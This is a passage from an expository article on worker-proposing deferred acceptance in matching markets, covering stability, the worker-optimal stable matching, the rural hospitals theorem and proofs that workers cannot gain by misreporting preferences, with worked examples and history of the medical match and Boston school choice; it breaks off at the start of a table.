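# Worker-proposing deferred acceptance and the incentive to report preferences truthfully

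## What is a matching market, and what counts as an honest report?

In a matching market, people or organisations on two sides each need a partner from the other side, care which partner they get, and cannot settle the matter by price alone. For example, a newly qualified doctor and a hospital have to choose each other. Worker-proposing deferred acceptance is a procedure that takes a ranked list from every worker and every firm and uses the lists to pair them. Gale and Shapley (1962) first published it in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*. Most of the later interest in it comes from two facts. The result is stable, meaning roughly that no worker and firm would both rather have each other than what they got, and no worker can get a better job by submitting a false list, though firms can sometimes get a better worker that way.

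The early papers speak of men and women, or of students and colleges. The logic is the same for workers and firms.

### Workers, firms and stable matchings

In the simplest version of the model, each firm has one position to fill and each worker wants one job. Each worker has a preference list that ranks the firms she would accept from best to worst. Any firm she leaves off is unacceptable to her, meaning she would rather stay unmatched than work there. Firms rank workers in the same way, and a firm may prefer an empty position to some of the workers who want it.

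The rankings are strict, with no ties. Gale and Shapley required an applicant who was indifferent between two colleges to list them in some order anyway. A list also shows only the order of a worker's preferences, not their strength. A worker who slightly prefers f1 to f2 and a worker who much prefers f1 and would only just accept f2 both write "f1, f2".

Workers and firms do not negotiate wages in this model. Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, treats the wage as part of the job description, so a worker who ranks one firm above another has already taken the pay into account. The American market for hospital interns worked this way around 1950. Hospitals fixed salary and duties in advance and did not negotiate them with individual candidates, as Roth (1984) reports in *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents*.

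A matching gives each worker at most one firm and each firm at most one worker. Take a market with two of each, in which everyone finds everyone acceptable:

| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f2 | f1 | w1, w2 |
| w2 | f1, f2 | f2 | w1, w2 |

Suppose an official pairs w1 with f2 and w2 with f1, but w1 prefers f1 to f2, and f1 prefers w1 to w2. Then f1 can let w2 go and hire w1, which makes both f1 and w1 better off. A worker and a firm in this position are a *blocking pair*. A matching is *stable* if it has no blocking pair and nobody in it has an unacceptable partner.

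This market has seven possible matchings (two that pair everyone, four with a single pair, and the empty one). Only one is stable, and it pairs w1 with f1 and w2 with f2. Worker w2 would still prefer f1, and f2 would still prefer w1, but neither can switch because f1 prefers w1 to w2 and w1 prefers f1 to f2.

If f2 now removes w2 from its list, matching them is no longer stable, because f2 alone can undo the match by refusing w2. In the stable matching, w1 still goes to f1, but w2 has no job and f2 has an empty position.

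A market can also have several stable matchings. In the smallest case, given by Gale and Shapley, worker w1 prefers firm f1 and w2 prefers f2, but f1 prefers w2 and f2 prefers w1. One matching gives both workers their first choice, and the other gives both firms theirs. Each is stable because the side that gets its first choice won't agree to swap, so workers and firms disagree completely about which matching is better. Gale and Shapley leaned towards the applicants, on the philosophy that colleges exist for students rather than the other way around.

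Some evidence suggests that stability matters in practice. In *The Origins, History, and Design of the Resident Match*, Roth describes how regions of the British National Health Service each devised their own scheme for placing young doctors after the market ran into trouble in the 1960s. Several schemes produced unstable matchings and collapsed once applicants and hospitals learned to make arrangements outside them. The schemes that produced stable matchings survived. Roth concedes that the regions also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

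### Why a clearinghouse collects lists

Workers and firms could in principle find a stable matching on their own by making and refusing offers, but the timing of offers causes problems. American hospitals competed for interns by hiring earlier and earlier, until by 1944 they were making appointments two years before the job began. Medical schools stopped this in 1945 by withholding information about students until an agreed date. Hospitals then began competing over how quickly students had to answer offers. A student with an offer from her third choice wanted to wait for news from her second, but if the hospital waited and she refused, its next candidates might already have gone elsewhere. In 1945 students had ten days to reply to an offer. Roth writes that by 1949 the American Hospital Association was rejecting even twelve hours as too long.

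A clearinghouse removes the time pressure of responding to offers. Everyone ranks the possible offers in advance, and a central office uses these rankings to process all the offers together.

The office needs a fixed rule, called a *mechanism*, for turning lists into a matching. The mechanism uses only the lists that participants submit, and the office can't check these against their true preferences. So a proof that a mechanism always produces a stable matching applies only to the preferences on the submitted lists. If those lists are false, the mechanism can leave apart a worker and a firm who truly prefer each other to their assigned matches, and the office can't tell from the lists that this has happened.

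### Misreports and strategy-proofness

An honest report lists all the firms the worker would accept, and only those, in her true order of preference. Any other list is a misreport, whether or not she chose it for its effect on the match. For example, a worker misreports if she leaves off a firm she would love to join because she thinks she has no chance there. With three firms there are sixteen possible lists, counting short ones and the empty one, so every worker has one honest report and fifteen possible misreports.

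A list is a *dominant strategy* for a worker if it gets her a partner at least as good as any other list would, whatever everyone else submits. A mechanism is *strategy-proof for workers* if the true list is a dominant strategy for every worker, whatever her true preferences are. Let P be her true list, Q any other list, R the lists of all the other participants, and m(P, R) the partner she gets. Strategy-proofness requires that she like m(P, R) at least as well as m(Q, R) for every P, Q and R. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez write in *School Choice* that no student can ever benefit by *unilaterally* misrepresenting her preferences. The word "unilaterally" matters because the definition does not rule out gains by groups of workers who lie together.

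"For every R" is a strong requirement. In a market of three workers and three firms, the five other participants can submit their lists in 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations, many of which include unwise or untruthful lists. For every combination, the true list must do at least as well as each of the fifteen possible misreports.

Strategy-proofness is much stronger than the property that honesty is a worker's best choice *provided that everyone else is honest*, which game theorists would describe by calling universal honesty a Nash equilibrium. Advice based on the weaker property no longer applies once a worker suspects that somebody else is lying. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, she can ignore what the others do.

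Strategy-proofness means that an honest report gets a worker a match at least as good as any lie would, so a lie can leave her no worse off. For example, a worker who is certain to get her first choice can reorder the rest of her list and still get that choice.

### A rule that invites lying

Many plausible mechanisms are not strategy-proof. One of the most natural is *immediate acceptance*. In the first round, every worker applies to the first firm on her list, and each firm permanently hires the applicant it likes best. In the second round, workers still without a job apply to their second choices, and each firm with an open position hires the applicant it likes best. Later rounds continue down the lists in the same way. The rule seems generous because it is meant to give as many workers as possible their first choice.

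Here is a market in which it goes wrong:

| Worker | True list | Firm | True list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f2, f3 | f1 | w3, w2, w1 |
| w2 | f1, f2, f3 | f2 | w1, w2, w3 |
| w3 | f2, f1, f3 | f3 | w1, w2, w3 |

If everyone reports honestly, w1 and w2 both apply to f1, which hires w2. Worker w3 applies to f2 and is hired as the only applicant. In the second round w1 applies to f2, but the position is already filled, so she ends up at f3, her last choice. She and f2 are a blocking pair, because f2 ranks her above everyone else. If she had misreported her preferences by listing f2 first, f2 would have hired her over w3.

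Her incentive to lie depends on how likely she is to get f1. Suppose the three jobs are worth 10, 8 and 1 to her, and she thinks there is a probability p that w2 has dropped out of the market. An honest list then gets her f1 with probability p and f3 otherwise, which is worth 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p on average. Putting f2 first gets her 8 for certain. The honest list is better on average only if p is above 7/9, or about 78%. If p is 50%, the honest list is worth 5.5 on average, compared with 8 for the lie. Under deferred acceptance, where a firm holds on to an applicant only until a better one turns up, the same honest list would be worth 10p + 8(1 − p) on average, which is never below 8.

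The example of w3 shows how the two properties differ, because honesty is her best report when the others are honest but not when w1 lies. If everyone is honest, she gets f2, her favourite, so she cannot gain by lying. If w1 lies and puts f2 first, an honest w3 loses f2, finds that f1 has already hired w2, and drops to f3. If she had put f1 first instead, f1 would have hired her, since it likes her best.

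Boston assigned children to public schools by this rule until 2005, which is why economists also call it the Boston mechanism. The children were in the position of workers. Fixed priorities for siblings and for children living nearby, with a lottery to break ties, took the place of firms' preferences, rather than the schools' own choices. In its school guide, the city advised parents who wanted a better chance at their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools". A parents' group recommended either ranking a less popular school first or following a popular first choice with a "safe" second.

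Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, looked for signs of this advice in families' lists for the 2001–02 school year. At Lyndon elementary school, 151 families ranked the school first and only 45 ranked it second. At the Quincy, 187 ranked it first and 35 second. Both schools had more first-choice applicants than seats, so ranking either one second gave a family no chance of a seat there. The researchers could not observe families' true preferences, and a steep drop might be sincere, because a family may be willing to travel for one excellent school but otherwise prefer one nearby. But the two schools stood out sharply from others in their zones, which is hard to explain by taste alone.

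Other families seem not to have understood the rule. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats and 618 first-choice applicants, and 536 families ranked it second even though a second-choice ranking could not get them a seat. In the three grades that the researchers studied, between 77% and 86% of children got the school at the top of their list. But some families had changed their lists to suit the rule, so nobody could say how many children got the school they wanted most. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously to replace the rule with student-proposing deferred acceptance.

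### Where deferred acceptance came from

American medical students had noticed much the same trap half a century earlier. The planners of the national internship match first proposed a rule that paired students and hospitals that ranked each other first and then worked down through the lower rankings. A student who took a "flyer" on an unlikely first choice could therefore find her second choice full. According to Roth, W. Hardy Hendren, then a student at Harvard Medical School, organised a committee to object, and the planners substituted a procedure from an earlier regional scheme, the Boston Pool Plan (unrelated to the school rule). In its first year, 1951–52, the match handled 5,681 students and 10,414 positions. Roth later proved that the substitute always gives the same matching as deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing. Gale and Shapley didn't know about the match when they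 published their paper in 1962, and Gale heard about it only in the 1970s. They had started from college admissions, where an applicant may fear that telling a college it is her third choice will hurt her chances there, and they suggested that their ideas might be of use in "certain phases of the admissions problem". In 1998 the match, by then called the National Resident Matching Program, switched to a version in which the applicants propose.

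## How does the algorithm work, and why is the result stable and best for workers?

Deferred acceptance differs from immediate acceptance in one respect. A firm that likes an applicant holds her proposal instead of hiring her, and it can still drop her if someone better turns up. The steps are:

1. Every worker proposes to the first firm on her list.
2. Each firm compares its new proposers with the worker it already holds, if there is one. It holds the acceptable worker it ranks highest and rejects the others for good.
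3. Every worker who has just received a rejection proposes to the next firm on her list. A worker who has come to the end of her list stops and stays unmatched.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until nobody has a new proposal to make. Each firm then hires the worker it holds.

In a clearinghouse, "w1 proposes to f2" only means that the office has got as far as f2 on w1's list.

### A run with three workers and three firms

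The lecture notes *Stable Matchings* illustrate the procedure with the following market, the *first example* from here on. Everyone finds everyone acceptable.

| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f2, f1, f3 | f1 | w1, w3, w2 |
| w2 | f1, f3, f2 | f2 | w3, w1, w2 |
| w3 | f1, f2, f3 | f3 | w1, w3, w2 |

In the first round, w1 proposes to f2, while w2 and w3 both propose to f1. Firm f1 ranks w3 above w2, so it holds w3 and rejects w2. In the second round, w2 proposes to f3, which has had no other proposal and holds her. No firm rejects anyone in this round, so the procedure stops. After four proposals, w1 is matched with f2, w2 with f3 and w3 with f1.

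The same steps work with the two sides exchanged. If the firms propose, f1 and f3 both start with w1, and f2 starts with w3. Worker w1 prefers f1 and rejects f3. Firm f3 then tries w3, who prefers the offer she holds from f2, and finally w2, who has no other offer. This takes five proposals and gives a different matching:

| Participant | Partner when workers propose | Partner when firms propose |
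|---|---|---|
| w1 | f2 (first choice) | f1 (second choice) |
| w2 | f3 (second choice) | f3 (second choice) |
| w3 | f1 (first choice) | f2 (second choice) |
| f1 | w3 (second choice) | w1 (first choice) |
| f2 | w1 (second choice) | w3 (first choice) |
| f3 | w2 (third choice) | w2 (third choice) |

Both matchings are stable. Three workers and three firms allow 34 matchings, including those that leave some workers and firms unmatched, and the other 32 are unstable. The proofs below make it unnecessary to check each one.

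### Why the procedure stops

A worker never proposes to the same firm twice. With n workers and m firms, there are therefore at most n × m proposals, so the algorithm must end.

Gale and Shapley give a slightly tighter limit for a market with n workers and n firms in which every worker and firm are acceptable to each other. Once a firm has received a proposal, it always holds a worker. When the last firm gets its first proposal, all n firms hold a worker and no worker is left over, so the procedure ends without that firm rejecting anyone. Each of the other n − 1 firms keeps one worker and rejects at most n − 1, so there are at most (n − 1)² rejections. Every round before the final one contains at least one rejection, so there are at most (n − 1)² + 1 rounds, or n² − 2n + 2. Every proposal leads to either a rejection or a job, so there are at most (n − 1)² + n proposals.

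With three workers and three firms, the algorithm takes at most five rounds and seven proposals. It reaches both limits in the market where immediate acceptance went wrong. In that market, w1 and w2 rank f1, f2, f3, and w3 ranks f2, f1, f3. Firm f1 ranks w3, w2, w1, while f2 and f3 rank w1, w2, w3.

| Round | Proposals | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w1 and w2 to f1, w3 to f2 | f1 holds w2 and rejects w1; f2 holds w3 |
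| 2 | w1 to f2 | f2 holds w1 and drops w3 |
| 3 | w3 to f1 | f1 holds w3 and drops w2 |
| 4 | w2 to f2 | f2 keeps w1 and rejects w2 |
| 5 | w2 to f3 | f3 holds w2 |

Under immediate acceptance, w1 lost f2 by trying f1 first. Here f2 has made no commitment to w3, so the attempt costs w1 nothing.

### Why the result is stable

As the algorithm runs, each worker moves down her list, and a firm replaces the worker it holds only with one it prefers. These two facts imply that the final matching is stable.

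Nobody ends up with an unacceptable partner, because workers propose only to firms on their lists and firms hold only workers on theirs. Now suppose a worker w prefers some firm f to her final result. She proposes in order from the top of her list, so she must have proposed to f and been rejected, either because she was unacceptable or because f held a worker it preferred. If she was unacceptable, she and f cannot be a blocking pair. Otherwise, f still prefers its final worker to w, because it replaces a worker only with one it likes more, so again they are not a blocking pair. In the first example, w2 prefers f1 to f3, but f1 rejected her for w3, whom it prefers.

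Dubins and Freedman (1981) point out in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* that the partial matching remains stable at every stage as proposals bring in more participants. That is, no worker and firm who already have tentative partners would both prefer each other to those partners.

The argument also proves that every market of this kind has a stable matching. Gale and Shapley showed that a market with only one side may not have one. In their example, four people have to share two double rooms. Person a likes b best, b likes c best, c likes a best, and all three put d last. Whoever shares with d wants to move out, and one of the other two likes that person best and is willing to move too. If a shares with d, for instance, c will leave b to share with a. So all three ways of filling the rooms are unstable. Deferred acceptance avoids this problem because workers only propose and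 firms only respond, whereas in the room problem everyone would have to do both.

### Why every worker gets her best stable partner

A firm is a *stable partner* of a worker if at least one stable matching pairs them. In the first example, w1 has two stable partners, f2 and f1, while w2 has only f3.

One might expect workers to disagree about which stable matching they want, with w1 doing best in one and w3 in another. Gale and Shapley themselves wrote that it was "far from clear" that a single stable matching could be best for every worker at once. But one always is, and the worker-proposing procedure finds it. The key is that **no firm ever rejects a worker who is one of its stable partners.**

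It is hard to see directly why such a rejection is impossible. The proof instead shows that there cannot be a first one, a trick that Cai and Thomas (2019) describe in *Representing All Stable Matchings by Walking a Maximal Chain*.

Suppose a firm does reject a worker it is paired with in some stable matching. Let the first such rejection be firm f rejecting worker w, and let M be a stable matching that pairs them. Since M is stable, f finds w acceptable, so it must have rejected her for another worker, v, whom it prefers. In M, w has firm f, so v must have another firm, g, or no job.

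If M matches v with a firm g, then g is a stable partner of v. So g has not yet rejected v, because the rejection of w is the first rejection of a worker by a stable partner. Since v proposes to firms in order of preference and her latest proposal is to f, if she ranked g above f, she would have proposed to g first, and g would still be holding her proposal. So she prefers f to g. If M gives v no job, she prefers f to that too, since she would not have proposed to an unacceptable firm.

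Either way, v prefers f to what she gets in M, and f prefers v to w, so v and f are a blocking pair for M. This contradicts the assumption that M is stable. There is therefore no first rejection of a stable partner, and so no such rejection at all.

Every firm that a worker ranks above her final partner has rejected her, so none of those firms is a stable partner of hers. Her final partner is a stable partner because the final matching is stable, so it is her best stable partner. If she ends up without a job, every firm on her list has rejected her, so she has no stable partner.

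The only rejection in the first example is f1's rejection of w2. If w2 were matched with f1, w3 would be at f2, at f3 or without a job. She prefers f1 to all of these, and f1 prefers her to w2, so w3 and f1 would block the matching. Although w2 and w3 both rank f1 first, only w3 can have it in a stable matching.

### Why every firm gets its worst stable partner

The same matching is the worst stable one for every firm. Suppose the worker-proposing procedure matches worker w with firm f, and let M be any stable matching that separates them. Since f is w's best stable partner, M gives w a firm she likes less, or none. If M also gave f a worker it liked less than w, or none, then w and f would prefer each other to what M gives them, and they would block it. So M must give f a worker it likes better than w, which makes w the worst stable partner f has.

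The cost to firms can be large. Gale and Shapley give this market:

| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f2, f3 | f1 | w2, w3, w1 |
| w2 | f2, f3, f1 | f2 | w3, w1, w2 |
| w3 | f3, f1, f2 | f3 | w1, w2, w3 |

The workers' first choices all differ, so the procedure stops after one round, with every worker at her favourite firm and every firm with the worker it ranks last. Another stable matching gives all six participants their second choice, with w1 at f2, w2 at f3 and w3 at f1. The procedure does not select this matching, even though it treats the two sides evenly. If the firms propose instead, they all get their first choice and the workers all get their last.

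Both proofs also work with the roles of workers and firms swapped, so the firm-proposing version gives every firm its best stable partner and every worker her worst. A participant who gets the same partner in both versions therefore has that partner in every stable matching. In the first example, w2 gets f3 both times, so every stable matching pairs them. That leaves w1 and w3 to be matched with f1 and f2. If either worker were unmatched, f1 or f2 would have an empty position, and that worker and firm would block the matching. There are only two ways to match both workers, and each version of the procedure produces one of them, so the first example has exactly two stable matchings.

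### Best among the stable matchings only

The result is best for workers among stable matchings, but a particular worker may prefer an unstable one. In the first example, w2 would be happier if the office sent her to f1 and moved w3 to f3.

The best stable partner may also be someone quite low on a worker's list. Gale and Shapley left their readers this market as an exercise:

| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
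|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f2, f3, f4 | f1 | w3, w4, w1, w2 |
| w2 | f1, f2, f3, f4 | f2 | w4, w1, w2, w3 |
| w3 | f2, f3, f1, f4 | f3 | w1, w2, w3, w4 |
| w4 | f3, f1, f2, f4 | f4 | w4, w3, w1, w2 |

The algorithm takes ten rounds, the most that four workers and four firms can need. For the first nine, workers displace one another at f1, f2 and f3, and in the tenth w2 proposes to f4. The final matching pairs w3 with f1, w4 with f2, w1 with f3 and w2 with f4. Three workers get their third choice and w2 gets her last, while three of the four firms get their first choice, even though the workers proposed.

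If the firms propose, the outcome is the same. Each worker's best stable partner is therefore also her worst, so the market has only one stable matching. The theorem holds here, but it guarantees the workers very little. An unstable matching could give w1, w3 and w4 their first choices and leave w2 where she is, but w2 and f2 would then both prefer to be matched with each other.

### Why the order of proposals does not matter

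Gale and Shapley had all the rejected workers propose at the same time. McVitie and Wilson published a version in 1971 in which participants propose one at a time, in any order, as *Fragile Stable Matchings* (2024) recounts. Dubins and Freedman describe a similar version, in which they imagine the firms lined up in a room while the workers wait in the hall. One worker at a time enters and proposes to her favourite among the firms that have not yet rejected her. If that firm now has two proposers, it sends the one it likes less back into the hall.

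The order in which workers propose does not affect the result. The proof that no firm rejects a stable partner relies only on workers going down their lists and firms keeping the best proposer so far, not on proposals being made in rounds. Every order therefore produces the one matching that gives each worker her best stable partner.

Workers make the same set of proposals whatever order they go in. A worker who has a stable partner proposes to her best one, to every firm she ranks above it, and to no others. A worker with no stable partner proposes to every firm on her list. In the first example the workers end up with their first, second and first choices, so any order takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 proposals. The order does affect which workers the firms hold along the way. If w3 goes first and w2 second, f1 rejects w2 immediately. If w2 goes first, f1 holds her until w3 proposes. In both cases w2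 then proposes to f3.

The freedom to choose the order of proposals is useful in proofs. For instance, one can hold back a single worker until all the others have stopped proposing, and then trace the effects of her proposals.

### Who gets a partner at all

Some hospitals in the American match, mostly in rural areas, kept failing to fill their positions because most students ranked them low. Echenique, Immorlica and Vazirani describe the episode in *Two-Sided Markets*. People wondered whether another way of allocating students would treat these hospitals better, but no stable matching could. Under the *rural hospitals theorem*, a participant who has a partner in one stable matching has a partner in every stable matching.

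McVitie and Wilson proved it in 1970 for firms with one position each. The proof needs only the two results above and some counting. Let A be the worker-optimal stable matching and B any other stable matching.

- Any worker who has a job in B also has one in A, because A gives her the best stable partner she has. So A employs at least as many workers as B.
- Any firm that fills its position in A also fills it in B, because A is the worst stable matching for that firm, and B cannot be worse. So A fills at most as many positions as B.
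- In any matching, the number of workers with jobs equals the number of filled positions. So A and B must employ the same number of workers and fill the same number of positions.

For example, if A employed 90 workers and B only 88, B would have to fill at least 90 positions with 88 workers, because B fills every position that A fills.

This shows that the numbers are equal. Since the workers with jobs in A include all the workers with jobs in B, the two groups must be the same people. The same reasoning applies to the firms.

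We can illustrate the theorem by adding to the first example a firm f4 that every worker ranks last. When the workers propose, none of them reaches f4 on her list, so its position stays empty. Suppose the firms propose instead, and f4 makes its first offer to w2. She has no other offer, so she holds it for two rounds. Then f3, which w1 and w3 have both rejected by now, makes her an offer she prefers. She rejects f4, and the other workers reject it too. Having the firms propose makes f1 and f2 better off, but f4's position still stays empty.

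*On the Allocation of Residents to Rural Hospitals* (Roth 1986) extended the theorem to hospitals with several positions. If a hospital doesn't fill all its positions in one stable matching, it gets the same doctors in every stable matching, so switching to another one can't give it more or better doctors.

*A Continuum Model of Stable Matching With Finite Capacities* (2022) notes that the theorem depends on strict rankings. Suppose f1 is indifferent between w1 and w2. Worker w1 ranks f1 above f2, w2 accepts only f1, and f2 accepts only w1. If f1 hires w1, then w2 has no job and f2 has no worker, but the matching is stable because f1 gains nothing by switching to w2. If f1 hires w2, then w1 goes to f2 and everyone has a partner. This matching is also stable, because f1 gains nothing by switching to w1. The two stable matchings therefore have different numbers of pairs. Worker w1 prefers the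 first matching and w2 prefers the second, so with ties there may be no stable matching that is best for all workers.

### The stable matchings in between

With strict rankings, a market can have many stable matchings besides the worker-optimal and firm-optimal ones. In the following example, ten of the 24 ways to give everyone a partner are stable. The example is due to the computer scientist Donald Knuth and appears in Cho's class notes, *Two-Sided Matching Theory* (2016).

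| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f2, f3, f4 | f1 | w4, w3, w2, w1 |
| w2 | f2, f1, f4, f3 | f2 | w3, w4, w1, w2 |
| w3 | f3, f4, f1, f2 | f3 | w2, w1, w4, w3 |
| w4 | f4, f3, f2, f1 | f4 | w1, w2, w3, w4 |

In one stable matching, M, w1 and w2 get their second choices (f2 and f1), and w3 and w4 get their first (f3 and f4). In another, N, w1 and w2 get their first choices (f1 and f2), and w3 and w4 get their second (f4 and f3). Workers w1 and w2 therefore prefer N, while w3 and w4 prefer M.

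The mathematician John Conway found a way to settle such disagreements in the workers' favour, which Roth explains in terms of pointing. Each worker points to whichever of her two firms she prefers. Here w1 and w2 point to their firms in N, w3 and w4 point to theirs in M, and all four firms are different. Two workers never point to the same firm. If workers w and v both pointed to f, one matching would pair f with w and the other would pair f with v. Suppose f prefers w. In the matching that pairs f with v, w has a firm she likes less than f, so she and f would block that matching and it would not be stable.

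Giving every worker the firm she points at therefore produces a proper matching, and this new matching is stable as well. A worker who wanted to block it with some firm f would have to prefer f to *both* of her old partners. The worker whom f gets in the new matching is its partner from M or from N, so the same two would already have blocked M or N. (By the rural hospitals theorem, a firm at which nobody points was empty in both, and then they would have blocked either one.)

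In Knuth's example, the new matching gives all four workers their first choices, but each firm gets the less preferred of its two workers. If the workers instead point to the firm they like less, the result is another stable matching, in which all four workers get their second choices and each firm gets the more preferred of its two workers.

One stable matching is higher than another if every worker likes it at least as well and some worker likes it better. Some pairs, such as M and N, cannot be ranked this way. But for any two stable matchings, there is a lowest stable matching that is at least as high as both and a highest one that is at least as low as both, and we can find them by pointing. Mathematicians call an ordered set with this property a *lattice*. The worker-optimal matching is at the top and the firm-optimal one is at the bottom. Moving down from one stable matching to another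 never makes any worker better off or any firm worse off.

The number of stable matchings can grow very fast as a market gets larger. Cai and Thomas consider a market of separate small markets, each with two workers, two firms and two stable matchings. Ten of these small markets have twenty workers and twenty firms in total. Either stable matching can occur in each small market regardless of the others, so the whole market has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stable matchings.

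One can also move down the lattice by restarting the procedure after it has finished. Suppose that, in the worker-optimal matching of the first example, f1 rejects w3, the worker it holds. She proposes to f2, the next firm on her list, which ranks her first and rejects w1. Worker w1 then proposes to f1, which ranks her first. This ends the chain of rejections, and the result is the firm-optimal matching.

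## Why can no worker gain by misreporting?

In the first example, w2 ranks f1 first, but f1 rejects her for w3, and she ends up at f3. No other list would have got her f1. Worker-proposing deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for workers, which means that no worker can get a better match by submitting a false list, whatever the other participants submit. Dubins and Freedman published a proof in 1981, and Roth (1982) proved the theorem independently in *The Economics of Matching*.

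### What w2 can achieve

The order of proposals does not affect the result, so the office can hold w2 back until the other two workers have finished. Worker w1 proposes to f2, w3 proposes to f1, and both firms hold them. When w2 then begins, f1 prefers w3 to her and f2 prefers w1 to her, so both reject her whenever she proposes to them. Firm f3 has an empty position and accepts her if she proposes. She therefore gets f3 with any of the eleven possible lists that include it, and no job with any of the five that omit it.

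She also can't improve her chances at f1 by proposing to other firms first. A proposal to another firm is rejected at once, fills an empty position, or pushes out a worker, who then proposes somewhere else and may push out another. Firms therefore get more proposals, and a firm replaces the worker it holds only with one it prefers, so the extra proposals can make f1 harder to get, but never easier. Dubins and Freedman built their proof on this observation. If Machiavelli proposes to additional firms, every proposal and rejection that would have happened without those proposals still happens eventually.

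A worker who reports honestly can still be harmed by other people's lies. Suppose w1 lists f1 first, although she prefers f2. Firm f1 ranks w1 highest, so it takes her, and w3 drops from f1 to f2. But w3 could not have kept f1 with any list, because f1 prefers w1.

### The proof

Anyone who has a partner in one stable matching has a partner in all of them. This result, the rural hospitals theorem, gives a shorter proof than the original ones.

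Suppose a false list gets worker w the firm f, while everyone else's lists stay fixed. We have to show that her true list gets her f or a firm she prefers. If f is unacceptable to her, this is immediate, because her true list never gets her anything worse than no job. So suppose that f is on her true list. For example, the true list might be g, h, f, k and the false one k, f, g. The proof goes from the false list to the true one through two others:

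| List | Example | What it gets her |
|---|---|---|
| The false list | k, f, g | f |
| f alone | f | f |
| The true list, cut off just below f | g, h, f | f or better |
| The full true list | g, h, f, k | the same as the line above |

1. Let M be the matching that results from the false list. If w now lists f alone, M is still stable. She has the only firm on her new list, so she won't join a blocking pair, and nobody else's list has changed. The market in which she lists f alone therefore has a stable matching that gives her a job. By the rural hospitals theorem, she has a job in all its stable matchings, and that job can only be f.
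2. Now let her submit the true list cut off just below f, and suppose this left her without a job. The resulting matching would also be stable if she listed f alone. Shortening her list to f creates no new blocking pairs, since any firm that could block with her under the short list could already have done so under the longer one. But step 1 showed that she has a job in every stable matching when she lists f alone. So the cut-off list must get her a job, and every firm on it is f or one she prefers.
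3. The full true list is the same as the cut-off list down to f. The office works down from the top and finds her a job before it gets past f, so the firms below f make no difference.

Reporting her true list therefore gives her an outcome at least as good as reporting the false one. This holds for any false list and any lists the other participants report, so the mechanism is strategy-proof for workers.

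The first two steps work for any mechanism that always picks a stable matching, and only the third depends on the workers proposing. If the firms propose in the first example, w1 gets f1 by submitting her true list (f2, f1, f3). If she lists only f2, she rejects f1's offer, and f1 makes an offer to w3, who gives up f2 to accept it. Then f2 makes an offer to w1, who gets her first choice. Her true list does worse because the office holds f1's offer while she waits for a better one.

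Step 1 also works if M is any matching that is stable for the false list, whether or not deferred acceptance would choose it. So Machiavelli could not gain by lying even if the office then let him pick his favourite among all the matchings stable for the submitted lists. Dubins and Freedman add this as a postscript to their paper.

### A description that makes the result easier to see

The usual description of deferred acceptance does not make it clear that honesty is best, and switching to another procedure that gives the same matchings, perhaps by asking the workers questions one at a time, cannot always make it obvious. *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) proves that no mechanism that always produces a stable matching is *obviously* strategy-proof in every market. In an obviously strategy-proof mechanism, the worst that could happen to a worker after she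 answers honestly is at least as good as the best that could happen after a lie. The standard procedure lacks this property because a worker who honestly lists f1, f2, f3 may end up at f3, while one who falsely puts f2 first may get f2.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, describe the same mechanism differently. Their description uses a trial run for each worker, in which the firms propose and she is left out. Her *menu* consists of the firms that would prefer her to the worker or empty position they end up with in the trial run. The mechanism matches her with the firm on the menu that she ranks highest. Because her list isn't used in the trial run, she can't change the menu, and an honest list gets her the firm she most prefers from that menu.

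In the first example, the trial run without w2 matches w1 with f1 and w3 with f2, and leaves f3 empty. Both f1 and f2 prefer their matches to w2, so her menu contains only f3. The menus of w1 and w3 contain all three firms, and each of these workers gets her favourite.

The new description makes strategy-proofness easy to see, but makes it much harder to see that the result is the same as that of deferred acceptance, which takes a separate proof. It also gives only each worker's own match. The same researchers proved that no small change to the usual procedure could show a worker her menu on the way to computing everyone's match. Any procedure that does this while still reading workers' lists from the top down must keep track of far more than one tentative matching. With n workers, the amount of information is comparable to n matchings.

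### Can workers gain by lying together?

Dubins and Freedman also proved that no group of workers can misreport so that every member gets a firm she prefers to the one she would get if the group reported truthfully. Two friends therefore cannot both gain by agreeing to lie for each other.

Let A be the matching when all workers are honest and M the matching when a group of them lies. Suppose every liar prefers M to A. Let G be the set of all workers who prefer M to A, including any honest ones. Every worker outside G is then honest. One can prove that some worker outside G blocks M with a firm. Since both submitted honest lists, they also block M under the submitted lists, which is impossible because deferred acceptance always produces a matching that is stable for those lists.

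First, suppose M matches some worker w in G with a firm f that no member of G had in A. She prefers f to her match in A. Since A is stable, f must have had a worker v in A whom it prefers to w. Worker v is outside G, so her match in M is no better for her than f, and it is not f, which now has w. She therefore prefers f to her match in M, and f prefers her to w, so v and f block M.

The other possibility is that the workers in G have exchanged firms among themselves. In the honest run, with workers proposing one at a time, let w be the worker who makes the last proposal by anyone in G, and let f be the firm she proposes to, where she stays. In M, f is matched to another member of G, u, who prefers f to her firm in A. In the honest run, u must therefore have proposed to f, been rejected, and then proposed to another firm, all before w's last proposal. So when w proposed to f, it was already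 holding some worker v whom it prefers to u.

Firm f now drops v for w. Worker v is outside G, because otherwise she would later propose to her firm in A, and w's proposal was the last from anyone in G. She prefers f to her firm in A, and she likes that firm at least as much as what she gets in M, so she prefers f to what she gets in M. Since f also prefers her to u, v and f block M.

Adding firms to the group does not help its workers either. Mandal (2023), in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability*, proves that if everyone in a group gains by misreporting, the group consists entirely of firms. When such a group misreports, no worker in the market gets a better firm than under truthful reporting.

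### A lie that helps others

The group theorem still allows some liars to gain while others end up neither better nor worse off. Dubins and Freedman first expected that if one liar gained, another would have to lose, but David Gale showed them a counterexample. The following market, which I will call the *second example*, is a slight variation on Gale's.

| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
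|---|---|---|---|
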